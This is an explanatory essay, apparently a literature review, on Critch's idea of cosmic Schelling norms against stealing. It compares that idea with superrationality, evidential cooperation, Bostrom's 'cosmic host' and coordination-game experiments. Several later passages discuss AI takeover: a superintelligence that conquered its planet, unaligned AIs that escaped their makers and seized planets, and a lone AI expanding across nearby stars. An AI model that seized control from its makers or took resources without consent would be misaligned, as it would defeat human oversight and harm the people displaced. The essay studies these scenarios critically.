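Altogether, 80 percent would say "good." But someone who understands only the simple reasons sees twice as much support for "bad" as for "good," and may wrongly conclude that "bad" is the cosmic answer. Critch thinks "good" is the better candidate if more successful civilizations are also better at understanding norms, but he says the case is hard to analyze.

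The game is difficult even for the 70 percent, who have to judge how many others have found the complicated reason. If they think few have, they may say "bad" to match. Then "bad" would be the most common answer in the guessing game, even though four fifths of the population would have answered "good" to the original question.

Humans could be in a similar position with stealing, if larger civilizations know arguments too long for people to examine. Critch speculates that one might rule out such arguments by mathematical induction on their length, but he doesn't offer a proof. He also observes that naive attempts to argue for the opposite answer usually fail. Those failures are some evidence for "stealing is bad," but they are mostly evidence about the arguments humans can find.

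### Is the conclusion built into the definition?

Critch defines stealing as involving a violation, a lack of permission and a destabilizing effect, so the conclusion that it is bad is hardly surprising. He largely accepts this. He chose a case with a very simple argument so that others could easily recognize it, and says the interesting part is how reasoning about other people's reasoning makes the answer more certain.

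However, a definition that makes the verdict easy to defend can leave out much of what people want to condemn. Suppose a gang takes a tenth of every shopkeeper's income on the first of each month. Everybody expects the payments, so they may not destabilize anything, and it is unclear whether they count as stealing under that definition. Critch's verdict in favor of consent over seizure would cover the gang, but that is a separate norm that needs its own argument.

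The verdict may also depend on how one divides the question. Some societies condemn theft among their own members but approve of stealing from outsiders. Critch says these societies already accept a norm against theft within their own group and can see that larger groups would have one too. A commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* replied that such a society might agree about the answer but find the question unnatural. If one asked separately about stealing from insiders and stealing from outsiders, its members would expect the answers to be "bad" and "good" respectively.

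Critch agreed that splitting questions is important, but he still expects the cosmic answer to be "bad" in both cases, because groups belong to larger systems that can flourish through trade or perish through internal conflict. He conceded that if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders, the answer might be outsiders, perhaps because people deal with them less often.

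The commenter also noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales, which makes conflict between nations harder to escape than conflict between individuals. Among many competing villages, those that control theft may outlast the rest, but far fewer alliances of nations have competed in this way. The case for a norm against stealing therefore probably gets weaker as groups get larger.

Civilizations with no causal contact don't form a larger system that could grow or collapse because of how they treat each other. One commenter had raised theft between such civilizations. When Critch appealed to a computational notion of causation, the commenter asked whether anything selects for that notion among civilizations that survive and grow.

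The commenter thinks civilizations are more likely to extend their habits to this case if they still have larger scales of coordination to discover, such as dealing with aliens they will one day meet. They are also more likely to do so if power is widely shared, since a company that had taken over its whole world would have little need for norms about outsiders. But Critch's definition barely applies here, because a civilization that can't affect another can't disturb the other's control of its resources. A norm against free riding would therefore need a different argument.

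### Wei Dai's civilization of aligned agents

Wei Dai tested the argument against his own work with AI coding agents, which write software with some independence. He often shuts down an agent that has gone wrong and takes back its resources, and his agents do the same to their sub-agents. He imagined a civilization that works the same way, with countless agents aligned to one central superintelligence that had taken over its planet by conquest or by mergers under threat.

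Such a civilization might think stealing is good, because waiting for permission often wastes resources, or it might never regard stealing as a moral issue. Dai concluded that the human norm against stealing depends on people having conflicting values and on a thief being unable to simply create a loyal agent to make full use of whatever is stolen.

Critch asked how often Dai intervenes, counting each token (the small piece of text a language model produces at each step) as an opportunity. If Dai took over after more than half the tokens, it would be strange to call the program an agent in its own right, and the boundary would belong around the larger system. If Dai rarely took over, Critch wanted to know why. Another commenter observed that today's coding agents have no resource boundaries or rights to violate. These replies fit the definition, since taking something back isn't stealing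 if nobody expected the sub-agent to keep it.

Dai said this wasn't his main point. He suspected Critch had chosen stealing because humans care about it, and saw no reason why other civilizations would try to agree on the same questions. Critch replied that he had started from his mathematical work on boundaries and then looked for an English word for taking things out of them. He added that trying to agree is part of the hypothetical game, and that he doesn't assume real civilizations try to.

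This answers the objection to C(Q), but it leaves a problem for acausal normalcy. The two people in Paris face the same question because they have arranged to meet, whereas nobody asks distant civilizations whether stealing is bad. If each civilization considers different questions, they may all answer correctly and still have no shared norm for how to treat each other. They have to arrive at the same questions on their own. Boundaries are easy to notice, which gives some reason to expect this, and even Dai's civilization has a boundary around it as a whole. But that civilization might think about resources in terms that make stealing an unimportant concept.

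The game hides this possibility by allowing only two answers, "good" and "bad." Dai's civilization might naturally say that the question doesn't arise. It could probably still guess "bad" by thinking about civilizations with more internal conflict, and would then recognize a norm that had hardly any role in its own life.

### Whose guesses count

A commenter who had lived in Paris for most of his life said he first thought of the square in front of Notre-Dame, the historic center and the point from which France measures its road distances. Another pointed out that people meeting strangers in New York might choose the Empire State Building, because tourists may not know about the more convenient information booth at Grand Central. Both would give a different answer if they were trying to match a different population.

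Critch welcomed the comparison because people belong to several populations at once and have to balance the different Schelling answers those populations would give. He thinks this balancing is much of what makes moral reasoning difficult. He also describes terrestrial norms, which come from asking the same questions of Earth's inhabitants and may be more specific than cosmic norms.

The cosmic population is much harder to specify than the population of Paris. One commenter thinks that if civilizations are weighted by the resources they command, Critch gives too little weight to bacteria and to singletons (civilizations controlled by a single agent) that have consumed their home planets. These might not need a norm against stealing. If Critch counts only civilizations that resemble ours, such civilizations could equally count only those that resemble them.

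Critch suggests letting the members of a population help define it. The process starts with any broad distribution D over possible minds. Each mind in D has its own idea of what a cosmically general distribution would be, and averaging these ideas gives a new distribution, D′. One can repeat this step to see whether the results settle down. Critch thinks it more likely than not that "stealing is bad" would be the answer in D, D′ and each later distribution, provided the reader doesn't choose D to get that result.

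A commenter worries that the process would converge on solipsists, agents who think the cosmic population consists only of solipsists. Suppose that 90 percent of D are cosmopolitans and 10 percent are solipsists. Cosmopolitans believe that the population has these same proportions, so they give some weight to solipsists, who give them none. Averaging these beliefs gives cosmopolitans 90 percent of 90 percent, or 81 percent. They lose a tenth of their share in every round and have less than 1 percent after 43 rounds.

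Critch replied by asking whether solipsism would help a civilization at every scale. He thinks civilizations do better when their members at least behave as if they know that others exist and do valuable things. This is a good reason to expect few solipsists in D, but in the example even a small number eventually takes over. This happens because they give others no weight. If they gave cosmopolitans 1 percent, the cosmopolitan share would settle at about 9 percent. Critch could avoid the problem by excluding solipsists or stopping after a few rounds, but he would then have to justify that choice to minds that might prefer a different one.

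### Guessing norms in the laboratory

Economists have used games like Critch's to measure human norms, and he cites their work. In a 2013 paper, *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, Krupka and Weber asked 199 participants at three American universities to rate various actions on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate." Participants received an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of a randomly chosen action matched the most common rating in their session, so they had a reason to report what they expected others to say instead of their own opinion.

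The actions came from two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with another. In the giving version, the decider starts with $10 and the other person with nothing. In the taking version, both start with $5, and the decider can give or take up to $5. The same final divisions are possible in both. Krupka and Weber converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the averages were as follows.

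| Final amounts (decider, other) | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The most common rating nearly always received more than half of the responses. Participants agreed closely about equal division and much less about extreme generosity. They also judged it worse to end up with $6 by taking $1 than by giving $4. This fits Critch's idea that people notice when someone crosses a resource boundary, even if the final amounts are the same.

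A separate group of 106 people then made the decision with real money. Leaving out the few who gave away more than half, 17 percent divided the money equally in the giving version and 37 percent in the taking version. Krupka and Weber had used the ratings to predict an increase. They modelled each person's choice as a trade-off between money and the appropriateness rating, and estimated that people would give up about $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of very inappropriate. Combining these data with two earlier experiments lowered the estimate to about $5.

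The results also support Critch's distinction between recognizing a norm and following it. In the giving version, 83 percent of raters called equal division very appropriate, but only 17 percent of deciders chose it, so the raters were evidently not just predicting what people would do.

The norms depended on what other options were available. When deciders could only share or keep $5, raters scored keeping all of it at −0.75. When deciders could also take $1 from the other person, the score for keeping the $5 and taking nothing rose to −0.26. If this is also true of other minds, civilizations with different options could judge the same act differently, even if they reason similarly.

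Later work has examined who does the guessing and whom they are trying to match. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, found much the same norms whether the respondents were deciders, recipients or uninvolved third parties. This resembles, on a small scale and in humans, Critch's claim that the answer doesn't depend on which member of the population you ask. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, had people born in the United States and elsewhere rate tipping and punctuality while trying to match the ratings of different populations. Krupka and Weber had reported earlier in this work that foreign-born students gave different ratings when matching Americans than when matching people from their home country. People can therefore estimate the Schelling answers of more than one population, at least when they know something about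 each.

These experiments don't test Critch's newer claims. All of Krupka and Weber's raters were trying to match each other's ratings, so the results don't show how much less they would have agreed if they had given their own opinions. The experiments also didn't test whether people become more confident, or more willing to take part, as the group grows.

The evidence about non-human minds is weaker still. The Parisian commenter on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's language model, the meeting question. It answered with the Eiffel Tower in English and the square in front of Notre-Dame in French. This is one person's informal test, but it suggests that even a single model's focal point can change with the language of the question.

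Language models learn from human writing, so if several gave the same verdict on stealing, they might only be repeating what people have written. Artificial agents that had developed in separate simulated worlds, without any human text, would provide a more informative test. If they had to compete for resources and still guessed the same norms about possession, this would support Critch's claim that such norms don't depend on human history. But the experimenters would have designed the worlds, and the agents might agree because those worlds reflect what people find natural.

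## Other arguments that distant agents would share norms

Critch derives shared norms from what most civilizations would call good or bad. Other writers give different reasons to think that agents who never meet would follow common rules, and some of their arguments require each agent to know much more about the others.

One case illustrates the differences. Civilization A finds a planet with rich mineral deposits and an intelligent species that can neither leave the surface nor resist newcomers. A and the inhabitants share no language, so A can't yet ask their permission. A could settle there now or use poorer, empty planets farther away.

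Critch's norms count against settling an inhabited world without the inhabitants' consent. To conclude this, A has to recognize that their world has a boundary and expect that most civilizations would disapprove of crossing it uninvited, but A doesn't have to know what else those civilizations value.

### Choosing as everyone who reasons alike will choose

In 1983 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed that rational agents can cooperate simply because they are all rational, an idea he called superrationality. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a simplified version of Hofstadter's game. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each answer C or D without consulting anyone. Answering C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, and answering D adds $5 to one's own. Each player does better with D whatever the others do, but everyone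 gets $38 if all answer C and only $5 if all answer D.

Hofstadter argued that if all the players are rational and have the same information, they will all arrive at the same answer. Each player is therefore deciding between a world where everyone answers C and one where everyone answers D. He compared the players to a child dividing 507 by 13, who works out the answer instead of choosing it.

Suppose twenty civilizations have each found an inhabited planet. Settling is worth 5 to the settler, and leaving the planet alone is worth 2 to each of the other nineteen, who care about such planets even though they will never see them. Superrational civilizations would all leave the planets alone, because each then gets 38 instead of 5. But if leaving a planet alone were worth only 0.2 to each of the others, each would get only 3.8 by doing so, and they would all settle. Superrationality therefore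 picks the common policy that best serves the agents' existing preferences, rather than supplying a norm of its own. The inhabitants' losses affect that choice only if the agents care about them.

Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, that one should act only on principles one could will everyone to follow, looks similar to Hofstadter's argument. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner, who played Hofstadter's game, said the imperative favored cooperating, but he defected. Kant's principle is supposed to bind people whatever they want and whatever others do, whereas Hofstadter's players want only money and have a reason to cooperate only if their choices are correlated.

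To follow the golden rule, A has to imagine living on the planet and treat the inhabitants as it would want to be treated. Superrationality doesn't require this, since A knows it is the finder. A gets closer to the golden rule if it follows the policy it would have committed to before learning its position. Suppose A was equally likely to be a finder or an inhabitant, and that the finder gains 5 from settling while the inhabitants lose 20. At that point, A would have valued a shared policy of settling at ½ × 5 − ½ × 20 = −7.5, so it would have committed to leaving such planets alone. Decision theorists call agents updateless if they keep to such policies after learning more, and Oesterheld argues that agents should be updateless.

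In *Good and Real* (2006), Gary Drescher applied this kind of reasoning to ethics in general. As Oesterheld describes it, Drescher calls superrationality "subjunctive reciprocity" and uses it to justify altruistic behavior, even for egoists. The beneficiary doesn't need to be able to return the favor. A would leave the planet alone because its restraint is correlated with the restraint of other agents, including some who could harm A. The result is something like ordinary decency toward anyone in one's power, which resembles the human norms Critch expects to be common. A needs reason to think that others choose as it does, but it doesn't need a description of them.

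Drescher believes that people already take such considerations into account without a theory of them. Some evidence comes from experiments with a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which participants defected 97 percent of the time after learning that the other player had defected, 84 percent after learning that the other had cooperated, and only 63 percent when they knew nothing. If they had considered only the effects of their choices, they should have defected every time. The pattern makes sense if they treated their own choice as evidence about the other player's, since that evidence is useful only when the other player's choice is unknown. But the usual explanation is that the participants acted irrationally.

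Hofstadter's own experiment gives little support to the idea that clever people converge on superrationality. Fourteen of the twenty players, who were his friends and colleagues, defected, and some of the six cooperators had other motives. One said he didn't want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

Oesterheld accepts the logic of superrationality but thinks it matters little on Earth, because people seldom play one-shot games with others they know to be very similar to themselves. People usually meet again, so ordinary reciprocity can sustain cooperation, and they often have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide.

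He illustrates the last problem with a postal worker who can predict replies to Hofstadter's letters almost perfectly. The postal worker tells one player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now reveals almost nothing new about the others, so the player defects too. Everyone else hears a similar prediction and does the same. Each player would have the same reason to defect even after hearing that all the others would cooperate.

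Superrationality therefore differs from simulation-based trade, in which A benefits from finding out exactly what B will do. A superrational civilization that examined its partners too closely could lose its reason to cooperate, unless it was updateless or had committed itself beforehand. A norm in Critch's sense is less fragile. A could learn that half of all civilizations settle inhabited planets and still expect most of them to call doing so bad, although A might no longer comply with the norm itself.

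### A compromise between many values

Oesterheld extends superrationality from agents on Earth to a universe that may contain vast numbers of agents who reason alike but have different goals. He named this multiverse-wide superrationality, but it is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview*, a list of research on the subject. Oesterheld recommends it to humans today because it doesn't require agents to model each other, whereas others usually discuss acausal trade as something for superintelligent AI.

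His simplest calculation concerns n agents who always make the same choice. Each can produce a benefit b for its own values, or a benefit h for each of k agents picked at random. If they all help others, any given agent has a chance of k/n of benefiting from each of the n choices. It can therefore expect

n × (k/n) × h = kh.

Helping is better if kh is greater than b. This doesn't depend on the total number of agents, which cancels out, or on how many other agents defect. Suppose settling the planet is worth 5 by A's own values (b = 5), and leaving it alone is worth 2 to each of three randomly chosen agents (h = 2, k = 3). A should then leave it alone, because A's own values get no priority and 6 is greater than 5.

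Oesterheld acknowledges that perfect correlation and identical situations are unrealistic. Another possible worry is that some agents do the opposite of A, so that A's restraint is evidence of their aggression. He replies that the agents in a group can't all be opposed to one another, because if A does the opposite of B, and B does the opposite of C, then A and C act alike.

He makes this precise with covariance, a measure of how far two quantities vary together. If cooperation counts as 1 and defection as 0, the covariance between two agents' choices is at most 1/4, and the average over all pairs in a group of n is at least −1/(4(n − 1)). For the average agent in a group of 1,001, the covariances with the other thousand therefore add up to between −0.25 and 250. Unless A has reason to think it is unusual, it can expect the agents who act as it does to matter more than those who do the opposite.

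Agents in different situations need some way to decide how much each should do for the others. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions,

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where u₁ is the first agent's utility function and λ₁ is its weight. This is the form that Harsanyi's theorem gives. The weights should give every participant the same gains from the compromise. If A gave its own values extra weight, it should expect others to do likewise, and everyone would gain less.

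Each agent can usually apply the formula in its own region without knowing exactly what the others are doing, because its actions don't physically interact with theirs. But if an agent wants, for example, at least one inhabited planet in the cosmos to remain undisturbed, the value of leaving this one alone depends on how many others have already survived.

Estimating the values and their weights is a larger difficulty. Suppose A divides the agents who reason as it does into three groups and has already put the groups' utilities on a common scale. The numbers in the table are invented.

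| What the group values | Effect of settling on its utility | Share, first estimate | Share, second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving other species undisturbed | −4 | 50% | 45% |
| Having as many thriving minds as possible | +6 | 30% | 35% |
| Knowledge | 0 | 20% | 20% |
| **Weighted total** | | **−0.2** | **+0.3** |

A five-point change in two of the shares reverses the answer, since A shouldn't settle on the first estimate but should on the second. Critch's approach avoids this calculation, because A only has to judge which verdict most civilizations would give. But it leaves out information that could matter. If an enormous number of people would die without the planet's minerals, ECL would include their deaths in the total, while A would learn from a pro tanto norm only that seizing the planet counts against the plan.

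The two approaches also treat the inhabitants differently. Under ECL, A gets something in return for helping an agent only if that agent's choices correlate with A's. A species that has never thought about such matters probably doesn't qualify, so its refusal doesn't count in itself. Its wishes can still count indirectly if correlated agents elsewhere share its values. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a superrational player gives weight for this reason to an opponent who has never heard of superrationality. For Critch, the inhabitants' consent matters because the boundary is theirs, whether or not anyone elsewhere agrees with them.

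Oesterheld thinks that biological and cultural evolution provide at least weak evidence about the values of distant agents. A could not help some agents even if it knew their values perfectly. He imagines a species that cares only about its own kind and can exist only under different laws of physics, so nothing A does could make its members better off by their own standards.

How accurate the estimates must be depends on how values are distributed. If values form small clusters with nothing in between, an attempt to help that narrowly misses its target may help nobody. If they fill a continuous region, a near miss helps a slightly different group, which is almost as good. Oesterheld suggests that a large enough universe would contain many of the variations in values that are missing on Earth. This would make rough estimates much more useful, although it wouldn't settle a case as close as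 the one in the table.

### Rules of thumb and the questions put to Critch

Gloor (2018), in *Cooperation heuristics*, the second part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR* series, proposes replacing the full calculation with simple rules. His first example is to help other cooperators' values considerably when this requires little sacrifice, and to avoid harming them when there is little to gain. If the empty planets are nearly as good, A should leave the inhabited one alone. If they are much worse, the rule doesn't give a clear answer.

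At this level, A would do much the same thing under ECL as under Critch's norms, and would need similarly little knowledge for either. But if A learned that hardly any correlated agents objected to settling, Gloor's rule would no longer stop A from settling, while Critch's norm would still require the inhabitants' consent.

Gloor would include only values observable on Earth. If civilizations elsewhere follow the same policy, each will help the values it knows best, so the restriction is less parochial than it sounds. Including more values doesn't necessarily increase anyone's gains, because each additional value system takes some of the participants' attention away from the others.

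He worries about what he calls superrationalizing, which is thinking that you follow one rule when a different one guides you. A might adopt the rule "develop unused resources, since growth benefits nearly everyone" because A is unusually good at settling planets. The rule it is actually following is "choose a principle that suits you." Other civilizations that reason the same way will choose principles that suit them, so A won't get the benefits it expected. A could make the same mistake with Critch's norms if it wanted the planet's deposits and therefore decided that they lie outside the inhabitants' boundary.

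Gloor calls his proposals highly speculative and doubts that people could work out the details well enough to benefit. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists work on ECL up to 2025 but says it isn't currently a research priority.

A reader who had reached similar conclusions through ECL commented on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* and asked, among other questions, who counts as a cooperator. The reader guessed, based on ECL, that everyone who sincerely seeks and follows the norms does. The reader added that whole kinds of beings might tend to defect, and that excluding them could eliminate some norms.

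For instance, if civilizations that live by conquest rarely cooperate, excluding them would strengthen the norm against settling inhabited planets. But A can't identify the members by their obedience to the norms if it must know the members to find the norms. ECL avoids this circularity by defining cooperators by how they make decisions. Critch's later essay avoids it by including all plausible civilizations, even those that break the norms, but A then learns only what they would recognize as good or bad.

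The reader also asked how to idealize norms, which means working out what people would want if they knew more or had thought longer. Suppose our ancestors valued monogamy because it limited sexually transmitted diseases. Tests and condoms have made that reason less important, so cooperating with our ancestors wouldn't require us to keep the norm. We might have to keep it if they valued monogamy for its own sake.

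The same question applies to settling the planet. Civilizations might disapprove because newcomers tend to bring disease and war, in which case a peaceful A with sterile equipment might be free to settle. If they object to intrusion itself, A wouldn't be free to, even with those precautions. Critch sets this distinction aside, but A would need to know the reason for the disapproval to judge whether its case is an exception.

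Oesterheld illustrates idealization with a thirsty woman who asks for a glass of water, not knowing that it is poisoned. Most people would respect what she would want if she knew. Moral views are harder to idealize, because the result can depend on the order in which someone hears the arguments. A study he cites found order effects even among philosophers. People may also be tempted to conclude that everyone else would agree with them if they thought clearly.

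His answer is to idealize people's values in whatever way they themselves would approve of. He concedes that this is very hard to find out in practice. Critch's guessing game makes the problem easier by leaving the reflection to the civilizations that answer. A still has to guess how far they have reflected and whether their verdicts have stopped changing.

Finally, the reader thought that ECL implies a single best compromise, from which any departure loses some of the gains, and wondered whether acausal normalcy also has a single optimum. It doesn't seem to need one. Civilizations could agree that taking an inhabited planet counts against a plan but weigh it differently against other considerations. They would lose some of the gains expected from ECL, but they could cooperate on the norm without first agreeing on how to trade off all their values against each other.

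### Norms backed by power

Fear of stronger agents could also support a norm of restraint. In Scott Alexander's short story "The Demiurge's Older Brother" (2017), a newly built superintelligence realizes that an older and stronger one may already exist. The new one reasons its way to a pact with the older one without meeting it. Under the pact, stronger agents spare weaker ones, because no agent can be sure that it is the strongest.

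Under the pact, A would leave the planet's inhabitants alone so that a stronger civilization is more likely to leave A alone. Suppose A would gain 5 by settling the planet and lose 1,000 if a stronger civilization did the same to A. Leaving the planet alone is then worthwhile if it lowers A's chance of that loss by more than half a percentage point. A needs to know very little about the stronger civilization except that it might exist and might reason in the same way. The story is fiction and provides no evidence that such a civilization exists or reasons this way, and a civilization certain of being the strongest would not have this reason to join.

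Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, considers the possibility that powerful agents elsewhere have already established norms. The "cosmic host" is his term for the entity or set of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation we live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, largely because the universe may be infinite or simulated.

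Like an acausal trader, the host could respond at home to what it predicts A will do, and so influence places it can't reach. One member of the host might want A to behave in a certain way because another member will predict A's behavior and respond to it. The host could also influence A in more ordinary ways, since A might one day meet the host or already be living in one of its simulations.

Bostrom describes several ways the host's members could come to share norms. Advanced societies might converge on the same values as they learn more and redesign themselves. Even AIs that escaped their makers' control might all depart from their intended values in the same direction. Members with different values could develop norms through contact, as people do, or by predicting each other's choices. Members in conflict might prefer a common rule to continued fighting, as two countries at war might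 both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them.

A would have a prudential reason to follow cosmic norms if doing so affected what happened to it or to things it cares about. Bostrom also offers three moral reasons. Cosmic norms, or idealized versions of them, might be part of what morality is. A might owe the host some deference, as a guest should follow the rules of a house even if they seem odd. And if moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion, the host may be better than A at discovering them.

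The paper describes the norms only in general terms. A good cosmic citizen is cooperative and modest, respects the host's preferences, and may use some of its resources for its own purposes. This doesn't determine what A should do about the planet. Bostrom gives the example of a couple who want their child to take over the family farm. They could give the child a serum that guaranteed it, but refrain out of respect for the child's autonomy. A host with that attitude would probably want A to let the planet's inhabitants develop in their own way, while a host that mainly wanted resources put to good use might prefer A to settle there.

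The norms also depend on how much each civilization's preferences count. Bostrom lists several possible voting schemes, including one vote per civilization, one per unit of energy, and more votes for more powerful civilizations. Suppose ten small civilizations control one unit of energy each and would forbid settling without consent, while a huge one controls twenty units and would allow it. The ban wins by ten votes to one if each civilization has one vote, but loses by twenty to ten if each unit of energy has one vote. Bostrom says we shouldn't insist on whichever scheme seems fairest to us if the cosmic order works differently.

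A powerful host makes it easier to explain why anyone would comply, because even a civilization that rejects acausal reasoning has reason to please one that may reach or simulate it. But the norms may no longer look familiar or kind. The host could permit the strong to take whatever the weak can't defend, leaving the planet's inhabitants with no protection.

Larger populations also carry more weight in Critch's cosmic answer, but he asks what their members would call good, which may differ from what they could impose on others.

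The moral reasons for deference are weaker if the norms come from power. Bostrom compares A to a guest in someone's house and to a new immigrant who should obey the law. But guests and immigrants usually chose to come, and the house belongs to the host. Neither A nor the planet's inhabitants chose to enter the cosmos, and none of them can leave it. The inhabitants would also be harmed by A's obedience. The argument from the host's better moral judgement also fails if the norms merely reflect its members' bargaining strength, since they would be little evidence of what those members believe is right. A might still have to comply to avoid punishment, but that wouldn't make settling the planet good.

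A would also need to know who holds power and what they want. Bostrom accepts that, without communication, our own moral thinking might seem to be our only evidence about the host's moral views. He suggests imagining how a disinterested observer, or one with a different evolutionary origin, would see the question. This is close to Critch's method and has the same advantage of requiring little information. But it is better suited to finding out what reflective beings would approve of than what powerful beings have imposed.

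Bostrom also suggests keeping options open until one can hear from the host or comes closer to knowing as much as it does. This gives A a good reason to use the empty planets first, since it can settle the inhabited one later but may be unable to undo the damage from settling it now. But he cautions that cosmic norms might also require things of us now.

*What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply to Bostrom, asks whether his idea has any concrete or empirically useful content. It argues that Bostrom relies on poorly supported assumptions about what advanced AIs would want, whether aliens would be rational and expansionist, and whether such different minds would come to think alike. Critch's argument also requires some agreement between minds, at least on simple questions such as whether stealing is bad, but it depends much less on expansion. If most advanced civilizations stayed at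 home, few would have power over distant regions and there might be no host to obey, but these civilizations could still agree that it is bad to settle someone else's planet without asking.

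## Who makes up acausal society, and whether the strong would respect the weak

Whether civilizations would agree on such a rule depends partly on what they are like. Critch's examples suggest a society of rough equals who reflect on how to treat each other. Some of his readers expect most of that society's members to be machines that displaced their makers, or civilizations that never stopped expanding. These readers also doubt that agents far stronger than humans would ask humans for permission.

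### Machines and empires

In his comment on *Acausal normalcy*, Wei Dai writes that he thinks AI puts human civilization at very high risk, and that he sees no reason to think humans are unusual among civilizations that haven't yet built artificial general intelligence. If he is right, many civilizations lose control of the AI they build. The agents left to trade or agree on norms may then be mostly unaligned AIs, with goals that nobody intended.

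This would make it much harder to estimate what the acausal economy wants, because goals that arise by accident could be almost anything. It is less of a problem for the idea of shared norms, because even an AI that wants only paperclips needs to keep its factories, so it has some use for a rule against theft. But if it took its planet from its makers, it got everything it has by crossing a boundary without consent. It might correctly guess that most civilizations would call this bad and still take the next planet the same way.

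Another commenter expects the acausal economy to look "aggressively space expansionist", because civilizations that expand end up with most of the resources. If attempts to align AI usually fail, the commenter expects many agents in that economy to have distorted versions of their makers' values. For instance, an AI trained on some measurable stand-in for happiness might maximize the stand-in. Competition could then favor whichever distortions help an AI grow quickly or take over. Some values in acausal society might therefore look faintly human but not be ones that humans would endorse.

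A few expanding civilizations could have more resources than all the others combined. Suppose 1 percent of civilizations expand, and each of these has 1,000 times the resources of an ordinary one. A difference this large is quite possible, since a civilization that expands ten times as far in every direction gets 1,000 times as much space. Among 100 civilizations, the one expander would then have 1,000 units of resources and the other 99 would have one unit each, so the expander would hold about 91 percent of the total.

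Its share of influence depends on how influence grows with resources. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Acausal normalcy* thinks the norms of more powerful beings should count for more, but slightly less than in proportion to their power. The table applies four possible rules to the same example.

| A civilization with r units of resources has influence of | Expanders' share of all influence |
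|---|---|
| 1, whatever r is | 1% |
| r^0.5 (the square root) | 24% |
| r^0.9 | 84% |
| r | 91% |

"A bit less than in proportion" could therefore still leave the expanders firmly in control.

How A should weight civilizations depends on what it wants to know. If A hopes for a reward, civilizations with more to give matter more. In Critch's guessing game, an expander counts for more only if it has more members to answer, and an AI that filled a galaxy with one mind might count once. If A wants to know which civilizations will reach it, even 91 percent is too low a share for expanders, because civilizations that stay at home never arrive.

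### Does growth favor decent norms?

Critch's essay addresses a related fear, that acausal reasoning might imply that a species should stop trying to survive. He replies that most existing species exist because they want to, and would not have agreed to rules against their own existence. He calls this a stable fixed point, meaning a state that tends to sustain itself, because a species that wants to exist is more likely to survive and continue wanting to exist.

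This is a good reason not to expect a rule that everyone should die out. But each species only needs the rules to allow its own existence. "Everyone may live" would meet that need, but so would "those who can defend themselves may live" for a species that can defend itself. Conquest also biases the result, because a species that others have wiped out can't object. An unaligned AI may want to exist as much as anyone does.

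The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum draws a less comfortable conclusion from similar premises. Powerful beings probably tend to preserve themselves, protect their values and acquire resources, since otherwise they might not have become powerful. They might therefore favor a norm of helping powerful beings come into existence. The commenter is very unsure about this idea and asks which beings the norm would help. Countless beings are possible, and each would prefer help for itself, so the argument gives nobody a reason to build any particular one.

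Critch's argument about scale is a better response to the worry about conquest. He holds that norms which help groups at every level support larger populations, so peaceful norms should end up with more weight. Suppose ten neighboring civilizations have one unit of resources each. If they trade and leave each other alone, each grows to 3 units and the region has 30. If one conquers the other nine and the fighting destroys half of their resources, the conqueror has 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 units, which then grow to 16.5. In this example, the peaceful region would carry almost twice the weight of the conquered one.

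The peaceful region's advantage depends on how destructive the fighting is. If it destroys only 5 percent, the conqueror starts with 9.55 units and grows to 28.65, almost as much as the peaceful region. It might overtake the peaceful region by saving what the ten would have spent defending against each other. In both cases, the conqueror ends up with far more than the 3 units it would have had in peace. Critch's argument is fairly convincing for evenly matched civilizations, whose wars would be ruinous. It is weaker when a superintelligence faces a civilization like ours, because the superintelligence might win without damaging anything it values.

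In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch himself raises the possibility that aggressive civilizations could come to dominate through conquest. He accepts that civilizations may well fight over resources and that violent invasions probably happen. But he is "pretty sure" that threatening another civilization to take its resources is cosmically Schelling-bad. He thinks much of the case against stealing and killing also applies between civilizations.

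He adds that some cosmic norms concern how strictly to enforce norms, and that these leave local populations some freedom to develop their own ideas of what is good. On this view, a civilization that forced others to adopt the cosmic norms could be violating them.

This reply is about what civilizations would call bad, but the worry was about which civilizations will have power. Conquerors could own 91 percent of everything and still guess correctly that the answer is "bad". Tolerance can also hurt the weak, because a society reluctant to enforce its norms may be slow to stop an invader. Critch doesn't rely on the norm for protection, and speculates that humanity should put some resources into self-defense, though he doesn't know how much.

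### An AI without rivals

Critch's replies are weakest for a single AI that has taken over its planet and the nearby stars without meeting anyone else. Its desire to exist gives it no reason to want others to exist. It has no neighbors to trade with or fight, so it loses nothing by lacking norms about trade and war.

It would probably still need some rules for its own parts. A signal takes roughly 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like ours, so distant parts would have to make their own decisions, and they could get in each other's way by claiming the same resources. But if every part has the same goal, like the sub-agents in Dai's imagined civilization, the rules only need to prevent waste and don't have to address the consent of strangers.

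The AI could still work out that most civilizations would call conquest bad. It might refrain from conquest if it expected to meet an equal someday, cared about places it couldn't reach, or suspected that someone stronger was watching. Some AIs would probably have one of these reasons, but an AI with modest local goals and no fear of being watched might have none.

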